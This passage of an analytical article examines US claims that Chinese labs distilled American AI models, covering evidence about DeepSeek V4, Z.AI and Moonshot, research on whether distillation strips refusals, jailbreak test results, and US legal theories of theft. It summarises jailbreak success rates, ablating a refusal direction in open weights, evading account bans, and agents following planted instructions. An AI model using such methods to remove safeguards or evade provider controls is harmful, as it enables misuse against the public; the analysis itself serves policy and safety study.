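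The memo's phrase "a fraction of the cost" is less well supported, at least as a claim about what customers pay. CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found with similar ability and a similar price. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. At list prices, a job with a million tokens of new input and a million of output would have cost $5.22 with V4-Pro and $5.25 with GPT-5.4 mini. V4-Pro's main price advantage was on reused input it had already processed, which cost about a fifth of OpenAI's rate. If Kratsios meant the cost of developing a model, these prices don't test his claim, and DeepSeek's technical report doesn't give a total development cost.

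### Was V4 distilled from American models?

V4's release date is weak evidence that the memo was about V4 or otherwise connected to it. Kratsios named no model. Rumours of V4 had circulated for months, and Reuters had reported in February that DeepSeek was giving Huawei early access to a new model. DeepSeek must have finished most of the training well before the memo came out.

Anthropic's February count of 150,000 exchanges is the closest thing to a published link to V4. The exchanges took place before V4's release and covered reasoning and grading, both of which matter in V4's training. DeepSeek could have used them, but Anthropic did not trace them to V4, and Lambert expected them to make no real difference even if DeepSeek had. The September advisory named R1 and V3, but not V4, as the results of DeepSeek's distillation, although the agencies published it about four and a half months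 after the V4 preview and, by SemiAnalysis's dates, 26 days after the final version of V4-Pro.

Two days after the advisory, Anthropic published a 154-page report alleging that DeepSeek and Moonshot had been routing sensitive user data to Claude, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. A company that sends its users' questions to Claude could save the replies for training. To connect this with V4, an accuser would still have to show that DeepSeek saved the replies early enough to use them in training V4.

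DeepSeek has said that it did not intentionally use synthetic data generated by OpenAI, according to Emirates 24/7's *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run on Huawei chips*. The denial does not cover data from Anthropic or Google, or ChatGPT answers that DeepSeek may have picked up unintentionally from the web. The public evidence is therefore consistent with some distillation in V4's fine-tuning, but it is too thin to show that any took place.

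### What happened when access got harder

The closest thing to the missing test came in November, when Chinese companies seemed to be losing some access to American models. On 26 November, Reuters reported that Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on GLM-5.5, its next leading model, which it had planned to release that month (published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). One person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly to blame.

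According to Constantin's account of the Reuters report, a second person said that safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had also slowed work at Moonshot, which had begun distilling Google's and Meta's latest models instead. These admissions carry some weight because they are unflattering to the companies, since safeguards against distillation can only delay a developer that was relying on it. But the sources are anonymous, and neither company has confirmed what they said.

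Reuters also described a second obstacle, a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November and restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. GLM-5.5 was already late when the rule was a week old, so the rule can't explain much of that first delay unless data centres had started turning Chinese customers away in advance. At that point Z.AI hoped to release the model by the end of the year, but the person familiar with the matter expected the rule to push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On those dates, safeguards account for an unknown part of a delay of a month or two, and the chip rule could lengthen it.

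GLM-5.5's size may also explain part of the first delay. It is planned to have about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model underlying GLM-5.4, which Z.AI released that same week. A model that much larger needs more chips, and more can go wrong in developing it.

Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, a constraint separate from distillation. That would delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027. Rented chips may have mattered a great deal to its last model too. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3, the model that Kratsios had said Moonshot trained on Claude.

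The two effects may be impossible to separate fully, because distillation is partly a way of getting computing power. Lambert called it a shortcut to more compute. When a laboratory buys a million worked solutions from Claude, the American provider's chips produce them. A laboratory that loses this access has to generate the solutions on its own chips, and if those are scarce, both the lost access and the chip shortage cause the delay. Z.AI has partly opened a data centre that runs on Chinese chips, while Moonshot depends on renting computing power abroad, so the chip rule should hurt Moonshot more. If GLM-5.5 keeps being delayed even as Z.AI's data centre expands, the case that Z.AI needed American models' answers will get stronger.

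## Whether distilled models lose the original's safeguards

Kratsios's phrase "deliberately strip security protocols", quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, could mean that safeguards don't carry over from the original model to the distilled one, that developers remove them on purpose, or that the distilled models are more dangerous as a result. Experiments on small models can test whether safeguards carry over. Showing that developers removed them on purpose requires evidence of what those developers decided, and showing that the distilled models are more dangerous requires comparing them with another model.

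### Safeguards inside the model and around it

In the later stages of training, developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, usually by rewarding refusals over compliance. This behavior is then part of the model's parameters, so copying the parameters copies it too.

Other safeguards run on the provider's servers. A separate program called a classifier reads requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. The provider also runs the monitoring and account bans that distillers try to evade. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) noted that developers who release open weights have fewer safeguards available, especially for skills such as hacking that have both good and bad uses.

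A student model can't acquire these server-side safeguards by training on copied answers, because it learns to predict the teacher's words and a classifier doesn't write any of them. When the classifier blocks a request, the copier gets an error message or nothing, and would normally discard that example. A copier could record which requests the provider blocks and train its own classifier on them, but as a separate project. So this part of the claim is true of any distilled model, including one that an American start-up makes with permission.

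A distilled model could learn the original's refusals, because they are text, but only if its training examples include them. If a laboratory collects 100,000 solutions to programming problems, probably almost none of them are refusals, and a check that keeps only working code would remove those few.

### What copied answers pass on

Jahan and Sun tested whether a distilled medical model keeps the original's safeguards in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025). They sent 48,000 questions to Meditron-7B, a medical model, as if they were ordinary API customers. For about $12, they trained Meta's LLaMA-3 8B on 25,000 of the exchanges, all harmless. The distilled model then gave unsafe answers to 86% of harmful medical prompts, compared with 66% for Meditron and 46% for LLaMA-3 before training.

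Jahan and Sun concluded that distillation transfers the teacher model's skill without its safeguards. But their hand-written test had only 50 prompts, and the teacher, Meditron, failed two thirds of them, so it had few safeguards to pass on. The change in the student model, LLaMA-3, is more informative. Training on harmless medical answers nearly doubled its rate of unsafe replies, so it mainly lost caution it already had.

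*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) found similar damage in three small chat models. The researchers distilled a larger model from the same family into each, using a public set of about 15,000 harmless instructions. They also trained copies of the small models on the reference answers in that set, without the larger model. The table shows how many harmful requests each model answered on the benchmark where distillation weakened it most.

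| Student and benchmark | Before training | After distillation | Same data, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

For Gemma and Qwen, training without a teacher weakened safeguards slightly more than distillation did. This suggests that much of the problem comes from narrow fine-tuning in general, because training on a limited set of tasks changes parameters that refusals also depend on, and nothing in the data reverses those changes. The format of the data also mattered. When Budathoki and colleagues removed the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, distillation raised Gemma's figure only to 19.2% and left Qwen's almost unchanged, though Llama's still reached 29.8%.

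A developer can also choose to distil refusals. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused nearly everything, even harmless requests, yet its students became safer without picking up the excessive refusals. The method needs a teacher that scores the student's own answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) instead trained students on a teacher's written reasoning about safety. How safe the students became depended on the teacher, but bigger or more capable teachers didn't always produce safer students.

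Rarely used refusals seem harder to copy from text. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested teacher models that had been trained to refuse whenever a hidden trigger appeared, and did so almost every time. Student models trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, while those trained on the teachers' probabilities could inherit substantially more. Claude's customers get only text, so a Chinese laboratory would probably have to prompt specifically for refusals to copy them.

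### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also pick up traits that nobody can see in the training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues that gave subliminal learning its name. The researchers told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes said cats.

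The effect appears mainly when teacher and student share a base model or are closely matched. One proposed explanation is that a model's probability of producing one word is linked to its probability of producing certain others. Making the teacher favor cats would then slightly change which numbers it generates, and training a copy of the same model on those numbers would make the copy more likely to produce "cat" too. Training a model with different links on the same numbers wouldn't have the same effect.

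Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. In one test, a Qwen model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% afterwards, but in only 12.9% when the test omitted the opening instructions used in training. The effect also disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters instead of just a small add-on (the "LoRA" of their title). No accuser has suggested that Kimi or Qwen shares a base model with Claude, so this kind of subliminal learning is unlikely to have transferred much from Claude to either model.

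Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found a related effect between different model families. They made two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and one less willing. They had both versions answer the same science questions and kept only the questions both could answer correctly. They then trained student models on the answers and gave the students workplace scenarios in which an efficient choice put people at risk.

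IBM's Granite model avoided the harmful choice 51.5% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 28.1% after learning from the reckless one. For a smaller Qwen model, the figures were 58.7% and 31.0%. The two teachers would have chosen different words at only about 2% of positions in the answers, but leaving those positions out of the training cut Granite's gap from 23 points to under 10. The effect was weaker with teachers based on a model from the French company Mistral, and Granite showed little difference between learning from the cautious one and the reckless one.

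Tang and Yen saw no consistent effect on the students' refusals of harmful requests. This is weak evidence that refusals don't transfer, because their two Qwen teachers barely differed, complying with 5.0% and 5.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. The experiment does show that a student can pick up some of its teacher's caution from ordinary science answers. If that holds for larger models, training on Claude's answers could make a Chinese model more careful in some situations.

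### Tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, the US government's CAISI reported that R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model it tested, answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The American models included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* noted, so the 8% figure didn't come only from closed models.

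CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4, published eight days after the memo, covered ability and cost but not safeguards. Ten days later, FAR.AI, a safety research group, published tests of the model's safeguards. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found that V4-Pro refused every harmful request they made directly, on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. When they used jailbreaks, 98% to 100% of their attempts succeeded. One of the jailbreaks was a public one for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked without changes. DeepSeek evidently gave V4 refusals but didn't make them hard to get around.

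CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) has more mixed results. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks where it had to build a working attack on real software and nobody stated a malicious purpose. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models but fewer than other Chinese models.

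The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a finding by the non-profit SaferAI that GLM-5.2 refused none of the group's hacking or biology tasks, a harsher result than CAISI's. The wording of the testers' requests may explain the difference, since GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend on obvious signs of bad intent.

In its GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, CAISI left the American companies' server-side safeguards on but ran the Chinese models on its own servers without any. The results fairly reflect what users would encounter in each case, but the comparison is a poor test of whether distillation weakened the trained refusals, because an American classifier may have blocked requests that the model itself would have answered.

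### Distillation or the developer's choices

In tests by the firm Holistic AI, reported in TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*, MiniMax's model resisted 100% of jailbreaks, the same as Claude, while DeepSeek's resisted 87% and Moonshot's Kimi K2 only 42%. If distillation itself removed safeguards, MiniMax's model should have been the weakest of the three, because Anthropic accused MiniMax of by far the most exchanges in February. Three companies are too few to prove anything, though, and the score clearly depends on the test, since DeepSeek's 87% is hard to reconcile with CAISI's result for an earlier DeepSeek model.

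Moonshot's safeguards may also have improved. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Moonshot's later Kimi K2.6 and an Alibaba model withstood a three-year-old jailbreak that worked on DeepSeek V4-Pro. All three companies face accusations of distillation, so something other than distillation must explain the difference.

Open-weight models from companies that nobody has accused of distillation are the best available comparison. The scores below are for models as their developers released them, before the researchers trained them further. The scores can be compared within each study but not between the two.

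| Study | Model | Developer accused? | HarmBench requests answered | SORRY-Bench requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Yen | Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | Yes | 4.5% | 29.1% |
| Tang and Yen | Mistral Small 3.2 | No | 19.0% | 54.3% |
| Budathoki and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B (Alibaba) | Yes | 17.7% | 36.3% |
| Budathoki and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | No | 12.2% | 26.7% |
| Budathoki and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B (Google) | No | 11.6% | 16.0% |

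Alibaba's model was much stricter than Mistral's and somewhat laxer than Meta's and Google's. Both Qwen models came out before the late-2025 campaign that the US agencies described, so the table can't measure the effect of that campaign. It does show that refusal rates vary widely between developers for ordinary reasons, such as how much they spend on safety training, so a low score alone is not a sign of distillation.

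There is even less public evidence that an accused company deliberately removed safeguards. DeepSeek and Z.AI must have trained refusals into their models to get the results that FAR.AI and CAISI found. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.AI also added safeguards against malicious requests to GLM-5.3 and limited its most sensitive hacking features to vetted partners. Leaving refusals out of a distilled dataset could count as stripping safeguards, but a developer that only wants good code would leave them out anyway.

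Users can deliberately strip a model's safeguards once its developer publishes the weights. This is easy because, as the background to *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) explains, refusal corresponds largely to a single direction in a model's internal activity, and suppressing that direction suppresses refusals without retraining. CAISI therefore treats its results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse them. The same method works on open-weight models from Meta, Google or OpenAI, so the weakness comes from publishing the weights, not from distillation.

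### "Ideologically neutral and truth-seeking"

The second half of Kratsios's sentence echoes the two principles in Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions accurately and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers shouldn't deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers. The order's main example of such an ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion. Both principles are conditions for government suppliers and don't describe a specific mechanism inside Claude or ChatGPT that someone copying the model could undo.

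The more obvious departure from neutrality in Chinese models is political censorship. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. In a later CAISI test, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but 7% in English.

Distillation probably didn't cause this censorship. A student model that copied Claude's political answers faithfully would be less censored, and the difference between languages suggests that Moonshot trained the model for Chinese users and regulators. If DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe" answers, as Anthropic said, it used distillation as a tool for censorship, but it could have written the same examples without Claude.

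### Whether the models are more dangerous

The most recent government test was of Kimi K3, which Kratsios said Moonshot had trained on Claude Fable 5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published the day after his accusation, reported that K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting attacks. In a simulated company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would usually be harder to attack.

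K3 was therefore less capable at hacking than the best American models, but it had fewer barriers to misuse. The institutes had switched off the American models' server-side safeguards for this test, but the public versions keep them on. A criminal could prefer K3 for that reason. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that users of Russian-language hacking forums were already discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2. Struppek and colleagues add that a developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

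Distillation worsens this danger only to the extent that it made the models more capable, and nobody outside the companies has measured how much it did. Government testing could reduce the uncertainty, but a former State Department official wrote in Just Security that it has been "slow and sporadic". The official recalled that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

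## Whether unauthorised distillation is theft

Kratsios's post on X accused foreign companies of campaigns "to steal American AI". For that to be literally true, an American developer must have owned something, and a Chinese company must have taken or copied it, and done so unlawfully. American law treats these as separate questions, so a company can lie to get an account and then collect nothing that anyone owns, or copy something valuable by lawful means.

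In ordinary criminal law, a thief takes someone's property without consent and means to keep it from them, but Anthropic still has Claude after DeepSeek copies its answers. Distillation could still be theft under the special laws Congress has passed for information, which people can take without depriving the owner of it. But courts don't treat every wrongful copy as stolen property. In *Dowling v. United States* (1985), a man had been convicted under a federal stolen-goods statute for shipping bootleg Elvis Presley records across state lines. The Supreme Court held that the records weren't stolen goods under that statute, even though they infringed copyright. Anyone who calls distillation theft therefore needs to identify a law that makes it theft.

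### Who owns an answer

Copyright protects the works of human authors. The federal appeals court in Washington applied that rule to AI in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), when it upheld the refusal to register a picture whose owner had listed a machine as the sole author. Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection* describes a January 2025 report in which the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone generally don't involve enough human contribution to make the user an author. The Office also rejected arguments that the law should change to counter foreign competition, including the distillation of American models.

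An answer that Claude writes to an automated prompt therefore probably belongs to nobody. If the answer repeats a passage from a novel, the copyright in that passage belongs to the novelist, not to Anthropic. OpenAI's standard terms have also assigned to customers any rights OpenAI holds in the output, so the company would have to explain why it still owned that output.

The abilities behind the answers are even harder to own. The Copyright Act doesn't protect ideas, procedures, systems or methods of operation. A student model that learns from Claude how to find a bug has learned a method, and copyright would protect at most the words Claude used to explain it. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares distillation to two court cases. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade copied Sega's code to find out how to make games that ran on Sega's console, and in *Sony v. Connectix* (2000),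 Connectix copied PlayStation software to build a rival product. Courts allowed both because the companies were trying to get at functional parts that copyright didn't protect. A distiller copies less than either company did, since it never sees the code. But the comparison assumes "lawful access", which Anthropic and OpenAI dispute.

Copyright doesn't reward effort by itself, even though American developers have spent billions of dollars on their models and it seems unfair for a rival to benefit so cheaply. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a publisher had copied listings from another company's phone book, and the Supreme Court held that the work of compiling them didn't earn protection. The Court did stop one news agency from rewriting another's fresh reports for sale in *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), but it relied on a doctrine of unfair competition between businesses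 that courts have since confined to narrow circumstances.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, ruled out copyright and found patents a poor fit, adding that the leading laboratories haven't claimed that distillation infringes their patents. The conclusion about copyright seems right. The theft argument has to rest on something else that the developers own.

### What a customer can see and what stays secret

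The word "theft" is used most literally in trade-secret law. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a federal crime to steal trade secrets, including by fraud or deception. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also lets the owner sue. Both laws define a trade secret as information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret and that has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out.

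Sarah Tishler, a trade-secret litigator, wrote in Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that a frontier model's parameters and training methods easily qualify as trade secrets. But a distiller gets only the model's answers, which anyone with an account can read. Sokhansanj thought this made a successful trade-secret claim very unlikely under current law.

The hidden chain of thought is a better candidate, because providers withhold it from paying customers. Sokhansanj accepted that the case would be different if distillers obtained full nonpublic reasoning, but wrote that there was no evidence of this. Google and Anthropic have described attempts, but it is less clear whether anyone obtained the actual reasoning. If Claude made up an account of its reasoning on request, that account would not be a secret Anthropic had kept.

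A developer could also argue that the secret is the model's ability as a whole. Tishler quotes an analysis that calls this "the aggregate of learned representations", which the owner lets people use only through controlled access. Similarly, a restaurant can keep its recipe secret while selling the dish. But the law allows a rival chef to order the dish, taste it and work out how to make something similar.

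The Defend Trade Secrets Act forbids acquiring a trade secret by "improper means", which include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering. A laboratory that opened an account in its own name and paid its bills would have a good reverse-engineering defence, although Tishler considers it an open question whether breaking the provider's terms would defeat it. The defence would be much weaker if the laboratory had used a false name. The accuser would still need to show that the laboratory obtained something secret, since lying to get public information doesn't turn it into a trade secret.

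*Compulife v. Newman* (2020) is the most helpful precedent for the accusers. Compulife ran a website where anyone could get life insurance quotes. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million of them in four days, or over 120 a second. No single quote was secret, but the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that taking so many could still be improper:

> "a robot can collect more quotes than any human practicably could"

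Compulife later won on this point at trial, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld the result in 2024. Tishler thinks a court could easily apply the same reasoning to distillation. Sokhansanj regards the case as the outer limit of the law, because it concerned a proprietary database and allegations of copied software code.

Two differences favour Sokhansanj. Compulife's quotes came straight from its database, so collecting enough of them rebuilt part of it. Collecting thirteen million answers from Claude does not rebuild any part of Claude, and the student model trained on them has different parameters. Compulife had also invited people to its website, not bots, whereas Anthropic sells API access so that software can send requests in bulk. Anthropic would have to show that MiniMax broke a limit Anthropic had set, not just that MiniMax collected answers faster than a person could.

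Even with a good legal theory, a developer would have to prove what the defendant did with its model's answers. Tishler imagines a defendant who says it used a rival's model only to check its own. The developer's records might look the same whether that was true or the defendant had trained its model on the answers.

Companies that build on a distilled model could also face claims. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed a suit in which xAI alleged that an engineer had revealed its training techniques to OpenAI during a recruiting presentation. Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* explains that, in Lin's view, passively receiving a secret doesn't count as acquiring it. Moonshot couldn't use that defence, because sending millions of prompts isn't passive. A start-up that downloaded Kimi K3 is in a better position, but the law also covers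 people who use a secret when they "had reason to know" that someone had obtained it improperly. If K3 contains a trade secret at all, its American users would find it harder to claim they had no reason to know, because the September advisory named the model.

### The terms of service

Breach of contract is the easiest wrong to identify. OpenAI's terms prohibit using outputs to develop "imitation frontier AI models", according to Tishler, and Anthropic's contain similar restrictions. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports that Anthropic's February accusation included breach of contract.

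A broken promise isn't theft, however. If it were, a customer who shared a streaming password or ignored a website's rules on automated browsing would be a thief too. Sokhansanj objected that the concept would then have "no limiting principle". The usual remedy for breach is money to cover the resulting loss, which is hard to prove here. A distiller that paid for its tokens gave Anthropic some revenue, and Anthropic would have to show how much business it lost because distillation had improved a rival's model. No outsider has been able to measure that.

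Anthropic might also struggle to show that a laboratory had agreed to its terms. If the laboratory bought access from a reseller, known as a transfer station, it was the reseller that accepted them. Anthropic could argue that the laboratory knowingly got the reseller to break the terms, but it would need evidence of what the laboratory knew. Its position is stronger where it has traced accounts to particular employees of the laboratory, as it says it did for DeepSeek.

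Some courts also decline to enforce contracts that create copyright-like rights where copyright law grants none. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge William Alsup dismissed X's contract claim over scraping of its site, partly because X was trying to control the copying of posts that belonged to its users. The ruling could help a distiller argue that Anthropic can't use its terms to control text that nobody owns. That argument might fail, because other courts have enforced similar contracts.

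The defendants are also in China, and Tishler told the New York Times that it would be "very challenging" to deal with such conduct through an American court. American trade-secret law might still apply. In *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024), a federal appeals court applied it to a Chinese radio maker's worldwide sales because the company had marketed the products in the United States. Queries sent to computers in California might provide a similar connection. The difficulty is mostly practical, because Chinese courts seldom enforce American judgments. Anthropic could win its case and collect nothing from a company with few American assets.

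### False accounts and the criminal law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer "without authorization" or beyond the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a Georgia police sergeant hadn't broken this law when he took money to look up a licence plate in a police database, because he was allowed to use the database and only his purpose was forbidden. A customer with a valid account who trains a competing model on an AI model's answers is in much the same position.

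The law more clearly covers using someone else's login. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. Many proxy accounts are different, because people registered them as new accounts with false details and the provider let them in. A court would have to decide whether permission obtained by lying is valid.

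The best argument for calling distillation unauthorised access may come from what happens after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its internet addresses. The Ninth Circuit held that breaking the site's terms wasn't enough to violate the CFAA, but that continuing after Facebook had withdrawn permission was. According to Just Security, Anthropic says that new accounts appeared within hours when it banned old ones. If Anthropic can show that the same laboratory was behind both, the laboratory's conduct would closely resemble that of Power Ventures. Just Security considers the CFAA potentially a more direct fit than trade-secret charges, and Sokhansanj also calls it the more promising route.

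Another possible charge is wire fraud, which means using false statements, sent electronically, to get money or property. CNAS wrote that using fraudulent credentials to reach American platforms "may constitute wire fraud", and that payments connected with such offences could count as money laundering. A laboratory could not avoid liability just by showing that it paid full price. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a contractor who had lied to win painting contracts, even though the government had not shown that he meant to cause a financial loss.

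Prosecutors would still have to identify the property the laboratory obtained. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court held that depriving someone of information they would want before making a deal isn't enough for property fraud. So the lie isn't property fraud merely because Anthropic would have refused to sell to DeepSeek. The service or the answers might count as property, but no court seems to have decided this in a distillation case. The case would be much simpler if the account were bought with a stolen credit card, because the cardholder or the bank would be a victim.

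The Economic Espionage Act also has a more serious offence, for taking trade secrets while knowing or intending that this will benefit a foreign government or its agents. The public evidence about Beijing's role falls well short of proving such knowledge or intent. Prosecutors could charge ordinary trade-secret theft without proving any link to the Chinese state, but both offences require a trade secret.

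The House China committee has asked for an assessment of whether these criminal laws apply. In May 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Congress that it should criminalise intentional distillation that breaches a provider's terms. His proposal implies that such distillation isn't clearly a crime already.

As of early December 2026, no American developer appears to have sued anyone over distillation, and no prosecutor appears to have brought charges. The nearest cases concern related conduct. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen credentials for OpenAI models. CNAS reports that customers used the service to make sexual deepfakes, and that the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain. Sokhansanj mentions a trade-secret suit over jailbreaking that the parties settled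 before a court ruled on the merits.

The absence of a lawsuit is only weak evidence that the legal case is bad. A developer might reasonably decide not to spend years suing a defendant it couldn't collect damages from, or not to reveal in court how it detects distillers. It might also worry that the defendant's lawyers would ask what it had trained its own models on. But without a court ruling, "IP theft" remains the government's description of the conduct.

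### What American laboratories took

Elon Musk replied to Anthropic's February accusations by calling the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", as quoted by Just Security. He later admitted in court that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models, which weakens his standing to make that charge. In July, Beijing similarly accused American companies of training on Chinese examples, according to The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026).

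American developers trained their models on books, news articles and code without asking the people who wrote them. They argued in court that this was something like learning, which produces something new and leaves the original with its owner. A Chinese laboratory that trains on Claude's answers can make the same argument, and can add that a novel has an author with legal rights, while an answer from Claude probably has no owner. If training on a novel without permission isn't theft, it is hard to see how training on Claude's answers could be, at least when the laboratory gets them honestly.

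Anthropic's own case shows that a developer's liability can depend on how it gets its data. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on books was fair use, the exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries, and Alsup held that building a permanent collection from them wasn't fair use. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each book covered. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) dates the settlement's approval to July 2026 and calls the settlement a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material. That description is slightly misleading, because the piracy exposed Anthropic to the claim, and Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use.

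Two days after Alsup's ruling, another federal judge found for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but warned that training without permission would often be unlawful if authors could prove harm to the market for their work. Both judges relied partly on the lack of evidence that the models reproduced the authors' books. A later study described by Beck Reed Riden weakens the assumption that models don't do this. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text, and the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books.

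The first American appeals court ruling on AI training, issued on 29 September 2026, involved facts that resemble distillation. Ross Intelligence wanted to build a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, many using Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries that Westlaw's editors write for court opinions. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the Third Circuit held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them wasn't fair use.

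Ross argued that its customers saw only passages from public court opinions, never the headnotes. The court called Ross's use of the headnotes "minimally transformative at best" because both companies used them to help people find relevant law (quoted in TechSpot, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Ross could have written its questions from some ten million free court opinions. Ross used the headnotes because they were quicker, but the court said that "ease is not a justification for copying".

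Ross had also tried to get access to Westlaw under false pretences. According to Brinsa, one employee posed as a lawyer in solo practice, and another used a student account while hiding that he worked for a competitor. The court wrote that this counted against Ross to whatever extent good faith still matters in fair use. A Chinese laboratory that used false accounts to train a competing model on Claude's answers would have done much the same thing. The main legal difference is that people wrote Westlaw's headnotes. Thomson Reuters won because it owned the copyright in them, and Anthropic probably doesn't own a copyright in Claude's answers.

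Anthropic might not want courts to extend the Ross decision, because authors could use its reasoning against the company. Madigan (2026), writing for a group that represents copyright owners, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that they can. Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court was wrong and did a disservice to fair use. The trial judge had changed his mind about the case, as Bibas (2025) admitted when revising an earlier opinion. Mills reads the decision as barring fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. But the court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", and Claims Journal notes in *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) that Ross's product wasn't generative AI. Law360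 reports in *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* that copyright lawyers expect the parties in other AI cases to test the decision's reach almost immediately.

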